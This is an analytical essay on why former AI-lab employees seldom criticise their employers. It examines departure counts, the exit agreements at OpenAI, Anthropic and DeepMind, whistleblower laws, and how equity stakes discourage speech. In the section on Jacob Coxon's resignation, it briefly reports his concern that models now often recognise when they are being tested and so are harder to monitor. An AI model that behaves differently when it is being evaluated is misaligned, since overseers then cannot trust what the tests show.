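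Calvin French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) is the best-known friendly account by a former employee. He had worked there for about a year, most recently on Codex, its coding tool, and published the essay three weeks after leaving. He said he did not leave because of personal drama. He had previously co-founded a software company and wanted a fresh start. He described OpenAI as chaotic, secretive and full of duplicated work, but said the people he met were trying to do the right thing. He thought outsiders underestimated its safety work, which mostly dealt with practical risks such as abuse and self-harm rather than an AI seeking power.

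French-Owen's experience is compatible with Leike's complaint in 2024 that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", because they were describing different parts of a rapidly changing company. French-Owen joined in the month that Leike resigned, worked on a product, and mostly used "safety" to mean something other than the control of superhuman systems.

Several very senior scientists left Google DeepMind in 2026. In June, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, went to Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI. In August, Jeff Dean, who had spent 27 years at Google, left with three colleagues to start a company called Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, started a company now valued at $5.1 billion.

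Nolan names 13 people who have left since 2024 and reports no public criticism by any of them. Five unnamed current and former employees gave her reasons for the departures: large cash offers from rivals, frustration about Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. A former engineer also complained that people who had joined a research lab suddenly had to build products. Somebody who is frustrated that Google is behind may want it to move faster, so counting such leavers and people like Leike together as discontented would combine opposite opinions.

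### How many departures produce public criticism

Goldman's article names 12 people who had left OpenAI, mostly from its safety teams, and reports criticism from Leike, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, or 25% of the group. Two of the nine with no reported criticism in 2024, Todor Markov and Jeffrey Wu, joined ten other former employees in April 2025 in submitting a court brief opposing OpenAI's plan to restructure its business. Including them raises the share to five in 12, or 42%. Any tally made soon after a departure will miss people who speak later. Suchir Balaji, for example, left OpenAI in August 2024, and his criticism of its use of copyrighted material appeared in October.

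The share must be much lower for OpenAI as a whole. The company grew from about 770 people in November 2023 to 1,700 nearly a year later, according to Obsolete. With an average staff of about 1,235 and an annual leaving rate of 18%, roughly 220 people would have left in a year. Leike, Balaji and the twelve people behind the court brief make 14 known critics, which is about 6% of that number.

The 6% figure is rough. Including some people among the 14 who left in other years inflates it, while omitting other critics lowers it. Still, about 44 of that year's leavers would have had to criticise the company publicly for the share to reach 20%. A share below 10% seems more plausible, with safety researchers several times more likely to speak out than other leavers.

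The remaining 90% or more were not necessarily content, since OpenAI's exit agreement at the time discouraged criticism, and a leaver with a new job may have had other things to do. The size of the reaction to a post also doesn't indicate how many former colleagues agree with it. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views and Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 100 million, although Lichtenberg considered the two nearly identical in substance.

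### New hires and moves between labs

Hiring can change the staff more than departures do. In the example, 140 critics and 720 others remain at the end of the year. If the lab hires 140 replacements and only 10% of them are critics, critics make up 15% of the staff. If it instead hires enough people to reach 2,000, and 10% of the hires are again critics, their share falls to 13%, even though 70% of the original critics still work there.

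There is reason to expect recruits to be less critical than the people they replace. Someone who strongly objects to a lab's approach is unlikely to apply, and applicants have seen what the company has become. The former DeepMind engineer's complaint about products applied to people who joined before 2023, while a recruit hired in 2025 knew about Gemini and accepted the job anyway. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* argues that by the end of 2023 the vast majority of OpenAI's staff preferred to work at a conventional start-up, partly because it would make their equity valuable.

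The growth was fast enough to matter, since more than half of OpenAI's staff in late 2024 had been there for less than a year. French-Owen wrote that after about a year he had been there longer than roughly 70% of his colleagues. Many recruits come from ordinary technology companies. The Pragmatic Engineer lists Google, Meta, Stripe and Microsoft among the main sources for both OpenAI and Anthropic. SignalFire's 2026 report found that recruiting and human resources make up 9.2% of staff at six AI labs and finance another 5.1%, both higher shares than at the large technology companies.

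However, none of these sources includes a survey of recruits' opinions of their employer. Anthropic advertises its concern about AI risk, so it may attract people who worry about it more than average, and some of them will become critics if the company disappoints them. Recruits can also change their minds once they see how a lab works. Hiring probably lowers the share of discontented employees at a lab that is becoming more commercial, but this is an inference from who has a reason to apply.

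Moves between labs complicate comparisons further. SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. It did not say whether it had adjusted for the labs' sizes. If the eight-to-one figure compares the number of people who moved in each direction, and OpenAI had twice as many engineers as Anthropic, the ratio per engineer would be four to one. Zeki's newer data are consistent with this pattern. Of the technical staff who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

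At least 60% of DeepMind's technical leavers therefore went to another company that trains large models, which suggests that few of them had come to oppose training such models altogether. Some may have moved because they trusted the new employer more. If so, critics of one lab can become satisfied employees of another, and the two workforces' opinions will diverge further even if neither company changes its behaviour. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic over safety concerns will no longer be counted in surveys of OpenAI's staff. If she later criticises OpenAI in public, she does so as an employee, and probably a shareholder, of its main competitor.

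## Nondisparagement and confidentiality agreements

A lab can hold former employees to the contracts they signed. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to disclose the company's non-public information, such as the results of an unpublished safety test. A nondisparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even if the criticism is true and reveals no secret. For example, a former employee might read in a newspaper that her old lab cut a safety test short. A confidentiality agreement would still allow her to call that reckless, as long as she added nothing she learned at work, but a nondisparagement agreement would not.

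Journalists often call both nondisparagement and confidentiality agreements "NDAs", and companies often put both in one document. Confidentiality terms have an obvious legitimate use, since a lab's training methods are worth a great deal to its rivals. Nondisparagement terms are common in severance deals, which pay departing employees extra for signing. OpenAI's version was unusual because the company threatened to take away shares that employees had already earned if they didn't sign.

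### OpenAI's exit papers

Kelsey Piper, then a reporter at Vox, revealed the terms on 17 May 2024, the week that Sutskever and Leike announced their departures. Her article, as quoted by Willison (2024), said that the agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging that it existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

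Her second article, in Vox on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents and showed how the process worked. A departing employee received a separation letter and a general release, which is a promise not to bring legal claims against the company. The letter required anyone with vested equity to sign the release within 60 days to keep that equity, but in two cases that Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, an OpenAI representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another, who wanted two more weeks, was told that refusing to sign "could impact your equity".

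Most of the former employees signed, even though OpenAI offered them nothing new in return and signing only let them keep equity they had already earned. A California employment lawyer told Piper that the threat to vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

The post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes some of the clauses. Departing employees promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to any third party in a way likely to harm its reputation, and to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". Anyone who broke the agreement was liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur, with no upper limit, so a critical blog post could in theory have cost them more than they owned. The post originally claimed that the agreement banned anything that might hurt OpenAI's business, but Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the clause was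 only meant to stop departing employees from stealing business relationships. The post now includes his objection and a note that he may be right.

OpenAI first told one former employee that it could cancel his equity. After he refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, it told him instead that he would be ineligible for future tender offers, which would have left him almost no way to sell his shares. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's vested equity, even if it made that equity nearly useless to its owner.

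Signing did not remove the risk entirely. The incorporation papers of the holding company that managed OpenAI's equity gave it absolute discretion over who could take part in a tender offer. They also let it reduce any dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero. Former employees who had signed everything could therefore still lose the chance to sell their equity in a tender offer if they later displeased the company.

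### Altman's denial and the release of former staff

Sam Altman wrote on 18 May that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said he had not known about it and was embarrassed. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

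The documents in Piper's second article made these claims of ignorance hard to accept. Kwon's signature was on a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation papers on 10 April 2023, and they contained the same condition and the powers over dismissed employees and tender offers. He may not have read everything he signed. When Vox asked whether his signature contradicted his statement, OpenAI did not answer. None of the documents contradicts Altman's other claim, that OpenAI never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but a threat can silence people even if nobody carries it out.

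In a 23 May memo to former employees, seen by CNBC, OpenAI said it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed. It also promised to drop nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described this as releasing "a majority" of past employees.

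In a mutual nondisparagement agreement, the company also promises not to disparage the departing employee, so each side has something to lose from a release. OpenAI did not say which former employees had signed one. A former employee guessed that the release's exception for mutual agreements applied mainly to people who had left to found Anthropic. If so, the release excluded several of the people best able to compare the two companies.

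The letters also differed. One said that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", while another released its recipient from only the nondisparagement and nonsolicitation terms. A promise not to enforce a contract is weaker than a release, since the company could change its mind. Piper also noted that OpenAI had not promised to let critics take part in share sales. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change.

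### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024, had refused to sign before any of this was public. In a LessWrong discussion started by simeon_c, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity he was giving up was at least 85% of his family's net worth. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* put its value at about $2 million. If both figures are right, the rest of the family's net worth was at most about $350,000.

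He wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI later, although he did not yet know what he would say and was a bit scared of media attention. Even after refusing, he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined. OpenAI's promise of 23 May applied to people who had not signed, so refusing may have cost him nothing in the end, but he could not have known that at the time.

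Making departing employees choose between their equity and their right to criticise the company selects for critics with unusually strong feelings. A critic who would have given up $50,000 to speak freely, but not $2 million, had good reason to sign if their equity was worth $2 million. Of the people who left OpenAI with valuable equity before May 2024, those who kept their right to criticise probably cared more about using it than the critics who gave it up.

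### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic acknowledged in mid-2024 that it had also used nondisparagement terms, which it included by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. The company said it had never tied them to vested equity and had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June. Companies usually give severance agreements to people they dismiss or lay off, so many former Anthropic employees will never have received one.

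Some nondisparagement agreements were themselves secret. Nanda wrote in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months and signed a separation agreement in exchange for a cash payment. Both sides promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other and to keep the agreement's existence confidential. The agreement explicitly allowed him to report crimes and make disclosures protected by British whistleblowing law. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to advise him. He had no equity to lose, and in hindsight he thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak.

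In a public statement, Anthropic allowed everyone who had signed a nondisparagement agreement to say so, and promised not to enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns. A former employee who wanted to criticise something else, such as the company's treatment of staff, still had to ask to be released. Nanda asked, and Anthropic released him from both the nondisparagement and the secrecy clauses.

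He then wrote mostly favourably about Anthropic. He was broadly a fan of the company and had recommended its safety work to friends. His main criticism was that it might be too willing to build more capable models and worsen the race between labs. His case is a reason not to assume that everyone under such an agreement is hiding a scandal.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The restriction at Google DeepMind became public much later. On 21 October 2026, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries, and that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch, who had also just quit over military work, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. Current staff then checked their contracts and some found the same wording, according to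 IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A spokesperson later said that Google had removed the post-employment part from contracts for new hires. Existing contracts still contained it as of early November. Employees told The Washington Post that Google should remove it from those too, as NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reported.

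DeepMind put its clause in contracts that people signed while they worked there, whereas OpenAI presented its terms when people left. An employee who signs such a contract at the start has little idea what she might later want to criticise, and the company doesn't have to threaten her to get her signature. Any of the 13 former employees in Nolan's article who had worked in Britain may have been under this clause, so their silence is weaker evidence of goodwill than it seemed.

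Much less is known about the exit terms of AI staff at Meta and xAI, where there has been no comparable leak. Meta has enforced a nondisparagement clause against a former employee outside its AI work. In March 2025, an emergency arbitrator ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public-policy director, to stop promoting *Careless People*, her memoir criticizing the company.

### Confidentiality and internal reporting today

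Nondisparagement terms have therefore become less common at the labs since 2024, but confidentiality agreements have not, and they may matter more. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and became head of research at METR, which tests AI models, had signed the secret release. In a comment on the canaries post, she said that worry about financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable criticism. She listed confidentiality agreements first among the main obstacles to criticising labs about safety, because they forbid any criticism based on what a person observed inside.

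Sharma could not share his two internal documents after leaving Anthropic. Confidentiality agreements also restrict critics more than admirers, even though the wording is the same for both, because a company has little reason to pursue a former employee who reveals something favorable about its safety team.

When OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang, it accused them of sharing confidential information with "a third-party AI safety organization", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI did not identify the organisation or the information, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the alleged disclosure was.

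The labs encourage staff to raise concerns internally instead. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, OpenAI promises to protect people who do so in good faith from retaliation. OpenAI first published its policy in October 2024, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that Anthropic was about to become the second major AI company to publish one. In answers collected for Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy that was not public.

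In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded the companies' policies in its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis*. These are some of the scores, on what appears to be a ten-point scale.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers former staff, contractors and others | 10 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Covered people can easily find the policy | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
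| Explains how to report outside the company | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Overall average | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The top three averages are almost identical, but the policies had different weaknesses. OpenAI's was easy to find but covered few kinds of people, while Anthropic's covered many but was not public. Both companies have since changed their policies or planned to. Good internal channels could reduce public criticism by solving problems, or by taking in complaints that nobody acts on. Outsiders can't tell which, because none of the six companies in AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Companies* publishes the outcomes of internal reports.

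### Why secrecy made silence misleading

Nondisparagement agreements keep critics' views out of the public record while leaving everyone else free to talk. Keeping the agreements secret made this worse, because outsiders drew conclusions from the critics' silence without knowing its cause.

Suppose 20 well-known safety researchers have left a lab, of whom ten are critics and ten are content. With no agreement, eight of the critics speak out, leaving two critics and the ten contented people silent. A reader who assumes that a silent researcher is content will be right 83% of the time. If an agreement silences all ten critics, the same assumption is right only half the time. Readers who don't know about the agreement can't adjust for it, so they will go on treating silence as good evidence of contentment.

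Before May 2024, people could see that former OpenAI employees were unusually quiet, but they couldn't see why. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reprints a passage in which Piper wrote that speculation about the departures had filled the void "because no one who had once worked at OpenAI was talking".

As a remedy, the canaries post asked former OpenAI employees who were free to criticise the company to say so publicly. Nobody under an agreement would have to break it, but as more people said they were free to speak, the silence of the rest would become more suspicious. The idea takes its name from warrant canaries, which are statements on some companies' websites that they have never received a secret government demand for customers' data. If such a demand arrives, the company deletes the statement and readers can infer what happened.

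How much it reveals depends on how many free people take part:

share of the silent who are under an agreement = bound ÷ (bound + free people who stay silent)

If 40 of 100 former employees are still bound and 45 of the other 60 say publicly that they are free, 55 people remain silent and 73% of them are bound. If only six say so, 94 people remain silent and 43% of them are bound, barely more than the 40% in the whole group.

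The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed OpenAI's agreements, but only five had publicly reported being released when it was published. One former employee said that OpenAI had released him from the ban on criticizing the company but, as he read the email, not from the ban on mentioning the agreement. He could not announce his release without revealing the agreement, so he asked the company for permission, which it gave. He wondered whether others were staying quiet for the same reason.

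The post's main concern was former employees who had moved to AI policy or safety evaluation, including senior staff at the American and British AI safety institutes. A commenter replied that such people already avoid criticising individual companies to seem impartial. That is a fair point about their public statements, but an official who is secretly bound not to criticise a company still has a conflict of interest that her employer should know about.

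A canary shows that someone is free to criticise the company, but it doesn't show whether they want to. Their silence on other matters becomes somewhat more informative after they have declared themselves free. Barnes's comment was more useful than a bare declaration because she also explained what had restrained her.

### Measured effects in other industries

OpenAI's release of former staff from their agreements might have shown how much criticism the agreements had held back. If the agreements had been the main obstacle, the release would have freed hundreds of people to speak at about the same time. The largest known group to criticise OpenAI afterwards was the twelve former employees who submitted the court brief in April 2025, equivalent to about 2% of the people on the canaries list. Other former employees spoke separately, and some may have doubted that the release protected them.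 Still, the small number suggests that most former employees had other reasons for silence, or little to criticise.

Better evidence comes from California, New Jersey and Illinois, where laws that took effect in 2019 and 2020 stopped employers from using contracts to conceal unlawful conduct at work. New Jersey's law applied specifically to discrimination, retaliation and harassment. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) studied all three states. Earlier research found that nondisclosure agreements covered 57% of American workers, with rates from 41% in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services.

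The economists used reviews from Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers anonymously. They compared the change in reviews in the three states with the change elsewhere, and checked whether the difference was larger in industries where nondisclosure agreements were common. If reviews had become harsher in California for some unrelated reason, such as high rents, industries with few agreements should have shown the same change.

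Average ratings fell by about 6% after the laws, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), which summarises the final version of the study. That would take a company from 3.5 stars out of five to about 3.3. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. The section of the review on a job's disadvantages became 8% longer, while the section on its advantages stayed the same length. This last result is the most relevant to selection because it suggests that the agreements had suppressed bad news but not good news.

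Ratings fell mainly at firms that already had low ratings, so the agreements had mostly been protecting bad employers. Reviewers also became less likely to hide details such as their job title, which fits the idea that they were less afraid of retaliation. In the 2022 version, first-time reviewers accounted for most of the change, as one would expect if people who had previously kept quiet were joining the sample.

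Sockin and colleagues attributed 20% to 30% of the effect to news coverage of nondisclosure agreements rather than to the legal change, and found a similar but temporary fall in ratings after the Harvey Weinstein scandal. Publicity about these agreements may therefore make employees slightly more willing to speak even if the law stays the same. DeepMind staff were reading their old contracts within days of Liguori's interview.

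Press coverage seems to react similarly. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that after states weakened agreements that covered misconduct, companies received more coverage and the articles were significantly more negative. The increase was concentrated among companies with large workforces and high media visibility. AI labs are highly visible, though they employ fewer people than many large companies.

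These figures are better evidence for the direction of the effect at the labs than for its size. Lifting OpenAI's agreement could have had a larger effect than the state laws, which freed people to discuss only unlawful conduct, because the agreement covered every kind of criticism and put far more money at stake. But the effect could also have been smaller, because an anonymous review takes ten minutes to write, while publicly attacking a former employer can have consequences for years.

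### What the law protects

Most whistleblower laws stop an employer from enforcing an agreement against certain people who disclose certain things, often only to certain recipients. They do not cancel the agreement as a whole.

| Law or rule | Whom it covers | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1300 (2019) and Silenced No More Act (2022) | Employees, including those signing separation agreements | Disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace |
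| California's SB 53 (2026) | Frontier lab employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself |
| US National Labor Relations Act | Most private-sector employees, but not supervisors or managers | Acting together over pay and working conditions |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone, including staff of private companies | Telling the SEC about a possible securities violation |
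| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Reporting breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers in Britain | Disclosures in the public interest about crimes, legal breaches or dangers to health and safety |

California's contract rules matter most to OpenAI and Anthropic, both headquartered in San Francisco. The Silenced No More Act requires an employer to give a departing employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer about a separation agreement, and OpenAI's seven-day deadline allowed roughly that much time. The rules would not help a researcher who complains that her lab is behaving recklessly but legally.

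SB 53 fits her situation better, because the danger she reports need not involve a crime. It forbids labs to prevent such reports by contract or to punish employees for making them. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the law's definition of a covered employee excludes a recruiter or product engineer who learns of the same danger. The law also protects only reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It does not protect giving documents to a newspaper or to an outside safety organisation, the kind of recipient involved in OpenAI's accusation against the three researchers.

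In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that federal labour law bars employers from even offering ordinary employees severance agreements with broad nondisparagement and confidentiality terms. The ruling concerned employees' right to discuss their working conditions, not their right to discuss the risks of a product, and a later board can reverse it.

The securities rule forbids companies from obstructing people who want to contact the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements, The Information reported. An employee could report a lab that misleads its investors about safety, because it may be breaking securities law, but a lab that takes enormous risks without misleading anyone may not be breaking that law.

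The EU directive covers the widest range of people, and nobody can sign its protections away. It protects disclosures to the press or public only in limited circumstances, such as when earlier reports led to no suitable action or when there is an imminent danger to the public interest. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also addresses whistleblower protection, and its safety chapter applies to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*. DeepMind's London staff work outside the EU and rely on British law, which voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. Liguori's objection to military contracts might not count as a protected disclosure if the contracts are legal. One of her former colleagues suspected that the clause was unenforceable and existed "to basically intimidate people".

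The main gap in all these laws is therefore that they don't protect public criticism of conduct that is dangerous but legal. The employees behind the Right to Warn open letter of June 2024 objected that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity", as CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections* reported. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill part of this gap. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who tell regulators, Congress or their own managers about a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company has broken no law. No contract could waive those rights. The bill would not cover interviews or resignation letters, and Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025.

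Anthropic circulated a draft of another federal proposal that, according to Wiblin, would undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York by barring states from requiring labs to publish safety plans or report incidents. Its effect on SB 53's whistleblower provisions is unclear.

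## How equity rewards silence or speech

A critic may keep quiet to protect her shares even if her contract and local law allow her to speak. Her risk depends on whether the shares have vested, whether she can sell them, and which company issued them.

### Four kinds of stake

| What she holds | Cost of leaving | Cost of criticising the lab while employed | Cost of criticising it after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
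| Unvested equity | All of it | All of it, if the lab dismisses her | None, because she has already lost it |
| Vested equity she cannot yet sell | Usually none | A possible fall in its price, or exclusion from share sales | The same |
| Cash from shares she has sold | None | None | None, unless the company sues |
| Equity in a rival lab | None | None, and perhaps a gain | The same |

Employees who publicly criticize their lab risk losing their unvested equity, which anyone who has resigned has already given up. A critic who already plans to leave therefore does better to resign before speaking, which may help explain why resignation statements are so common at AI labs. A critic who would rather stay has a reason to wait for the next vesting date, and that wait can keep getting longer because companies often give valued staff new grants before the old ones run out.

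People who leave normally keep their vested equity, although options can expire if not exercised in time. OpenAI was an exception until May 2024 because its exit papers put vested equity at risk. Until former employees can sell their shares, their wealth still depends on the company's reputation and its rules for share sales.

Cash is the safest position, since the company cannot cancel it. Leaving still costs a person with cash her salary and future grants.

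Equity in a rival lab is common because many researchers move between labs. An Anthropic employee who still owns OpenAI shares would keep them if she left Anthropic, and they might gain value if her criticism of Anthropic sent customers to OpenAI. But calling for strict regulation of the whole industry could reduce the value of her equity in both companies.

### Weighing speech against shares

These costs fit into a simple comparison. A person speaks if:

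value of speaking > (probability of losing the equity × its value) + fall in the value of her shares

The value of speaking is the most an employee would pay to be able to speak publicly. The probability is how much speaking raises her risk of losing equity, so it excludes any risk she would face if she stayed silent.

Suppose two researchers, Maya and Priya, and a recruiter, Tom, each joined a lab a year ago with a $4 million grant that vests over four years. Each now has $1 million vested and $3 million unvested. All three want to criticise the lab publicly and expect that doing so would lower the share price by 0.1%, costing each of them $4,000. The researchers would be harder to replace than Tom, so the lab is less likely to dismiss them.

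| Employee | Would pay to speak | Chance of dismissal | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | $500,000 | 10% | $304,000 | Speaks |
| Tom | $500,000 | 30% | $904,000 | Stays silent |
| Priya | $200,000 | 10% | $304,000 | Stays silent |

Tom cares as much as Maya does, but only Maya speaks publicly. Priya faces the same risk as Maya but stays silent because she cares less. An outsider who sees only that Tom and Priya are silent cannot tell that their reasons differ.

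Maya would not resign just to speak, because resigning would cost her $3 million for certain. If she resigned for another reason, speaking afterwards would cost her only about $1,000, the fall in the value of her vested shares.

The price effect hardly matters to any of the three, and a single post may not move the price at all. The effect matters more to large shareholders. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, counting only the shares already issued, according to The Tech Portal. A person with 0.5% of those shares would own about $5.5 billion worth and lose $5.5 million from the same 0.1% fall. Ordinary colleagues may also resent the critic, since 5,000 people with Maya's grant would together lose $20 million.

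### Current vesting terms and valuations

Labs have shortened or removed their vesting cliffs to compete for staff. OpenAI cut its cliff from the usual twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending the cliff, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). xAI had made a similar change that summer. Anthropic's cliff is six months, according to Jacob Coxon, who resigned before reaching it. Individual terms can differ, and SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* notes that OpenAI's hiring materials do not set out one standard award.

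*Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI removed its vesting cliff so that new employees would take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any equity. The change also slightly reduces the equity they risk by criticizing the company publicly, though OpenAI presumably had other risks in mind. Without a cliff, the engineer in the earlier vesting example would own 1,100 of her 4,800 shares after eleven months instead of none. After the first year, the cliff makes no difference, and she still has three years of unvested shares to lose.

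Jacobs reports in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee across roughly 4,000 people, 34 times the typical figure for 18 other large technology companies before they went public. The average doesn't show how pay was distributed, and a few senior researchers may account for much of it. In August 2025, OpenAI also paid retention bonuses, some worth millions of dollars, after Meta hired away more than 20 of its staff.

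Rising valuations can multiply the value of an equity grant. OpenAI is reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was worth about $1.77 trillion at its offer price in June 2026. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price of $83, including employees' options and restricted shares, and its shares closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

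The April tender offer had priced the same Anthropic shares at $25.91. If Maya had $3 million of unvested shares at that price, they would be worth $9.6 million at $83. Her expected loss from a 10% chance of dismissal would rise from $300,000 to about $960,000. She would now stay silent, even though neither her opinion nor the lab's conduct had changed.

Share prices can also fall, which leaves employees with less money to lose by speaking. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reports that shares in Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, dropped sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who had kept theirs.

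### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on major projects including GPT-4o, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24, which cited his interview with The Wall Street Journal.

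Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) describes a researcher who accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards AI that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives". "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said that staff at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while staff at Anthropic understood the danger but believed that they had to build it first because no rival would be as responsible.

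The next day he told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that shares there vest only after six months. "I left before any of my equity vested," he said, so he had nothing to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI. Mills (2026), who reported the interview in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, gives no value for either holding.

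In the same interview Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried about what would happen later, because a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing its models. He also thought people sometimes used excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China to justify pressing ahead. He was also concerned that models had become harder to monitor, since they now often recognise when someone is testing them.

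Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it, not fake. Coxon also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. According to Mint, he wanted the labs to coordinate and perhaps pause work on making models more capable. He urged other researchers to demand different conditions instead of staying quiet.

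Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what AI leaders believe. His post makes a forecast and judges two companies' strategies, but it does not describe a specific failure at Anthropic. Newspapers that called him a whistleblower therefore used the word more loosely than Near and Miceli did, unless racing to build such systems itself counts as an illegitimate practice.

### What a sacrifice proves

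Economists use the term costly signalling for actions that are informative because someone who didn't mean them would not think them worth the sacrifice. In Michael Spence's example, employers can infer from a degree that an applicant is able, even if the course taught her nothing useful, because a less able person would have found it harder to finish. Similarly, a critic can show that she means what she says by giving up shares.

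Suppose that 1,000 people issue dire warnings about their employer, and half of them are sincere. If 40% of the sincere people but only 2% of the others would give up a large equity grant to speak, then 200 sincere people and 10 insincere ones would give it up. A reader who sees one of them do so can be about 95% confident that the warning is sincere.

An employee who has just forfeited his shares has little reason to advertise the company, which weakens the common suspicion that AI warnings are marketing because they make the product sound powerful. Coxon anticipated that suspicion, writing "This is not a marketing stunt." His OpenAI equity complicates the argument, since alarming claims about the power of AI could in principle raise that company's value too. But he also called OpenAI irresponsible and suggested a pause, so he was probably not trying to promote its shares.

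Forfeiting the shares does not show that Coxon's forecast is correct, because a sincere researcher who is mistaken about the risk may be as willing to give up an equity grant as one who is right. It is weak evidence for the forecast, since someone who stands to lose a lot has a reason to check her reasoning first. But it cannot replace evidence about the models or about what the company did.

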